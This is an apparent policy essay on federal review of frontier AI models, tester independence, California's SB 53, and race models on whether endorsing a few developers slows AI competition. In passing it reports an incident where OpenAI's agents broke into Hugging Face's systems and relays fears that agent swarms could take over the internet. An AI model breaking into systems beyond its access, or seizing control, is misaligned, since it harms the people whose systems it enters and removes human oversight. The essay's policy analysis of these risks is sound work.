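Critics have called the review a licence in all but name. The legal site Lawfare used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in the headline of an October article by Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. Protect Democracy makes the broadest charge, arguing in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can access them.

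Good evidence supports the part of this charge that concerns customers. In the 28 withheld messages, officials told developers which partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were making these decisions at least five weeks before the framework was finished. Even if the developers first proposed the partners, the government had to clear them.

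The part about releases is weaker, because the review is voluntary and no published record shows officials blocking a release. But a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Anthropic had lost earlier in the year.

A real licence would be more useful to the public. A driving licence shows that its holder passed a test whose contents are public, and a driver who fails can find out why and try again. The review offers outsiders neither assurance. The government's October letter didn't identify the companies taking part or the models covered. If a developer advertises that its model has been through federal review, customers can't tell whether the model did well, did badly, or was only kept in a secure room for 30 days. Developers would presumably keep quiet about embarrassing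 results, so customers would hear mostly good news regardless of how the models performed.

### How independent the testers are

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the President, so it was never as independent as a court. Its staff did have some independence from the White House, but they had less of it in 2026.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce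 Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months before. All of this rests on unnamed sources, but the accounts come from different outlets and are consistent with each other.

Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The concern is reasonable even if everyone is honest. The President has put his name to an accord with six developers, so a bad result for one of them would embarrass the White House as well as the company. A tester who reports to the White House will know this when deciding how to word a doubtful finding. But no one has produced an example of a finding that officials changed.

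There is better evidence that they stopped publication. In June the administration told the center to pause its public reports while it carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked about the reported pause in *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause was still in force in November. Readers of the center's earlier reports could at least have noticed a sudden change in tone, but with no reports they would have no sign of political pressure.

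The center also has little money and unstable leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. Some people welcome the move towards the White House because it could bring the center more money and attention. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more support, which is to the company's credit, though a developer that expects to pass also gains from having a respected examiner.

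More influence could help the center get officials to act on a result that shows danger, but it wouldn't give the public more reason to believe a reassuring result.

The NSA has far more money and expertise, but its director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards first. These centres have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

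The proposal would take more time and money, but it would deal with simple errors well. It would do less about political pressure because the assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays several of them.

### The case for closed testing

Supporters of the review have a good argument for keeping some of it secret. If officials publish exactly what they test, a hostile government learns what they don't test, and a developer can train its model to pass. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the strongest argument available to the administration, although the administration hasn't made it publicly. The argument supports hiding the test questions, but not the existence of a deadline or the name of the office in charge, since an attacker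 gains very little from knowing that a review takes 30 days.

Voluntary access also has value that critics tend to overlook. A crash tester can buy a car without its maker's consent, but officials can't test an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates or a law compels the developer to hand it over. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing private information with the government, because they had let federal evaluators test their models. More developers have since agreed to such testing. If developers grant access only on the condition that officials keep the results private, officials may still be right to accept, since they can warn a developer about a fault or help a power company prepare for a new kind of attack.

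This is a strong defence of the testing, but the public still can't infer safety from an endorsement, because only the officials know the results. A government that agrees not to publish results in return for access should be careful about praising the companies concerned, since the public can't tell whether the praise is based on those results or on politics.

Officials could also publish more without revealing any test. They could list the models they had reviewed, the date of each review, and whether the developer had fixed every serious problem before release. Publishing this would give developers a reason to fix those problems first.

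### California's alternative

California has approached the same problem without endorsing anyone. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) lets developers decide how to manage risk but requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law is meant both to reduce risk now and to produce evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

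Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against a published safety plan, which they can't do with an official's signature. If a developer writes that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, a journalist, a rival or a former employee can point out that it didn't. The duty to disclose also covers companies that are out of favour in Washington, and it doesn't lapse when a new president takes office. Because the law produces documents rather than a list of trusted companies, a cautious purchasing department can't copy an official list the way pension funds did with credit raters.

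The law still relies heavily on the companies, which write their own plans. A developer can therefore comply by promising little, much as a signatory of the September accord can pass an audit of weak controls. Under the law, however, outsiders can read a weak plan and compare it with a rival's. Ziosi and the other contributors acknowledge that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. It must also settle basic questions, including how detailed the plans should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

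Independent experts are scarce in California too. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state's emergency office, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. People who move like this bring useful knowledge, but a state that wants to check developers' claims has to hire from the same small group as the developers.

SB 53 also didn't apply where it would have been most useful in 2026. According to Axios, the state laws don't cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in September the federal framework had no public standard for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

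## Whether endorsing a few developers slows the race

Even an endorsement that gives buyers no useful information could make AI safer if it reduced competitive pressure, which is the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead. Supporters can argue that customers and investors will favour the endorsed developers, so fewer others can afford to keep up. The smaller group of leading developers could then more easily agree on precautions. A company that expects to keep its customers also has less reason to rush when a rival announces a better model.

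This argument assumes that a race with fewer developers is safer. That is usually true in theory, but the reasons for it also show how government backing could make a race worse.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

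A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8. The less capable team wins because it takes less care, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent instead of 10 percent.

The kind of race depends on two numbers, µ and enmity (e). When µ is large, differences in ability usually decide the winner, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

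Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

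se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, where n is the number of teams, every team takes every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, to make up the difference. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could overtake it if it were more careful. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

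| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams don't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, the winner of a large field is unlikely to be a weak team that cut corners. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. The risk is so low in these cases that the exception hardly matters.

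Under the formula s = µ/(en), lowering enmity is an alternative to having fewer developers. Only the product of e and n matters, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. With five teams and no knowledge of capabilities, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A consortium whose members profited from each other's success could lower enmity without excluding anyone, but an accord with six signatories would not be enough to achieve this.

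The findings about knowledge pose a problem for government-backed groups, because reports of dangerous capabilities also reveal a developer's progress. Officials could reduce this problem by passing on accident reports and safety methods while keeping measurements of progress to themselves. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that developers find it harder to trust each other when they can't see what the others are doing.

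The model has one finishing line and one winner, so it exaggerates the pressure on companies that can come second and still make plenty of money. It also leaves out accidents by the losers. Its percentages are therefore useful for comparing kinds of race, but not as forecasts.

### One Western project

In the most extreme case, a government would back only one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined a merger of all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

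A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives an example of how competition for recruits can encourage safety practices (Amodei, 2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if people can tell careful companies from careless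 ones, and an endorsement that covers six developers equally makes that harder.

A merger's effect on competition with China is less clear. Pooling the companies' chips might give the United States a longer lead, which would let it slow down later, when models become most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend, however long the lead.

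It is also uncertain whether a single project would reduce theft. Such a project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for protecting them, but it would also attract more serious attacks.

Forethought concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No other Western company would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, and it would work more closely with the government than several separate companies could. At worst, a small group could use it to seize power permanently.

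Forethought called this a very uncertain best guess. It depends partly on the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which Forethought put below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent and believed a merger would reduce it a lot could accept most of the analysis and still want one.

The number of developers also affects risk, apart from any effect on racing. Suppose that each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of building a catastrophically dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 14 percent with three developers and 26 percent with six. To bring the total risk from six developers down to 5 percent, competition would have to reduce the risk from each to under 1 percent.

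Endorsing six developers is far milder than merging them, because separate developers can still expose each other's failures. But some of Forethought's worry still applies, because the fewer companies the government works with, the closer each can get to the President. Forethought also mentions ways to restrain a race without choosing favourites, such as requiring every developer to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

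### How backing can increase the pressure

An endorsement can speed up a race if the government presents it as part of a national effort to win. Basu summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that accepts those terms has the President's approval for moving quickly. An employee who then asks for another month of testing has to argue against the national interest as well as the release schedule. In the race model, this amounts to a rise in enmity. Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 would cancel the benefit of halving the number of teams.

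Favoured companies may also expect the government to rescue them. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a developer an extra $3 billion but carry a 10 percent chance of an accident costing it $40 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion, so the developer waits. If it expects the government to cover half the cost, its expected loss falls to $2 billion and it releases the model. Nobody has tested whether AI developers behave this way, and the government's treatment of Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon should discourage companies from relying on official favour. But a developer that ran national laboratories' research tools or power companies' defences could reasonably expect the government not to let it fail.

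Government backing may not reduce the number of rivals. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. High profits for the endorsed companies would therefore attract challengers. If those challengers can enter, competitive pressure returns, and if they can't, the government has slowed the race by entrenching incumbents. Supporters who want endorsement to slow AI have to accept some entrenchment or find a rule that also binds newcomers.

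### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become much faster. Second, Amodei thought that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

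Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have learned much from the weak models of that time. Current models provide far more to study, and he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
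3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The evaluators come first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Anthropic committed to that step alone.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The federal government did not respond with the same urgency. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) said the warnings were running into "political intransigence". In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News), Trump's adviser David Sacks said fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted product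 liability, rather than an approval system, to keep developers careful.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, but he overlooks the reason for a common rule. A developer that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Liability helps when a victim can identify the developer and the developer can pay, but it helps much less with a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

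Critics on the left also distrusted the companies, but wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a race for market share and investors' money was likely to end badly. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, and objected to giving Amodei so much power over its pace. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

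### The November plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei still rejected stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

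Other companies made their own proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it. He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells only one family of models, and that they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses are adopting. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

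The charge is fairly strong against the audits and risk assessments, unless a law exempts small developers or pays for their reviews. It is much weaker against the waiting period, because waiting would shrink the leaders' lead. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company in fifth place could use its new model for research immediately.

Amodei's motives may still be mixed. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Sceptics could see such warnings as a strategy for drawing regulators' attention to frontier AI while the company keeps racing to build it. Anthropic could best answer that suspicion by accepting a delay that hurts its own interests.

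### What developers have delayed

Anthropic's delay is the clearest so far. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety and security work wasn't going well enough. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

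Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay could use up about half of it. Investors did not seem alarmed. The company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons.

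Anthropic also adopted a wait of only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the plan that Amodei recommended for everyone.

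Even 84 days overstates the effect, because the researchers keep working during the wait. The safety nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. If the researchers used no AI for 14 days, they would do about as much work as they do in seven days with it, and so lose about a week. They should lose less than that, because they can still use older models.

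Developers have also held back releases. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws, and it later paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI reportedly paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled a release, but that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Withholding a model from customers protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow recursive self-improvement if the company keeps using the model in its own research. A delay in training or internal use is therefore better evidence that the race has slowed.

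None of this shows that endorsement slowed any developer. The September accord contains no limit on speed, and Anthropic presented its delay as its own decision. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. A full joint delay would also be legally risky without a change in antitrust law.

### Three endorsed developers and an outsider

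Suppose that the government endorses developers A, B and C, and that an equally capable developer, D, stays outside. A, B and C promise each other to take every precaution, while D does whatever suits it best. The race model shows who gains from this pact, again with µ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability:

| | Chance of disaster | Chance that an endorsed developer wins safely | Chance that D wins safely |
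|---|---|---|---|
| All four race | 50% | 12.5% each | 12.5% |
| A, B and C keep the pact | 9% | 21% each | 28% |
| A secretly breaks the pact | 18% | 25% for A, 17% each for B and C | 24% |

D benefits most from the pact, even though it hasn't joined. It skips about a quarter of its precautions and wins more often than anyone else. But A, B and C also do better than in the open race, because a disaster is much less likely. The common objection that a slowdown is pointless unless everyone joins is therefore too strong.

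Cheating is a more serious problem. If A secretly chooses the level of safety that suits it best, its chance of a safe win rises from 21 to 25 percent, while the chance of disaster doubles. B and C have the same temptation. An endorsement alone doesn't remove it, so the pact will hold only if each member can check the others. Evaluators inside the companies could provide those checks.

The pact also fails if skipping precautions gives a developer too large an advantage. At µ = 0.3, D wins 97 percent of the time against three careful rivals. Each member's chance of a safe win is then 1.0 percent, compared with 1.9 percent in an open race, so all three would rather race. The pact would still make the public much safer, cutting the chance of disaster from 93 percent to 25 percent. In this case, only an outside authority could make the companies keep their promise.

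Real developers have some idea of who is ahead, so it matters how far behind the outsider is. Suppose that D, the outsider, is 200 days behind A, B and C, works as fast as they do and never waits. If A, B and C wait 90 days with each new generation of models, their lead falls to 110 days and then to 20. A third wait would put D 70 days ahead. With 14-day waits, they could continue for fourteen generations, but each wait would give them much less time for safety work.

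If D is American, it may be only a few months behind, so a single 90-day wait could be enough for it to catch up. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American doubted that even a domestic pact was possible, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk did support Amodei's call in September, but supporting a slower pace is easy until somebody has to wait. Congress could solve this by requiring D to wait too. The endorsement would then add little, since the law would bind all four companies whether or not the President had endorsed them.

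If D is Chinese, an American law can't reach it. The three companies can wait only as long as their lead lasts, and they lose that lead if D steals a new model during the wait. Better security therefore makes a longer pact possible, which is one reason to count the fixes Anthropic made during its delay as real progress. An agreement with China could help more, but each side would need a way to verify it. Amodei says the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline can't show whether a laboratory has stopped training.

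The three companies could make their pact easier to sign by agreeing in advance on when it would end, for instance once D is no more than 60 days behind them. No member would then have to choose between breaking its word and letting D overtake it. But a member that wanted to start racing again could exaggerate D's progress, so someone outside the three companies would have to measure it.
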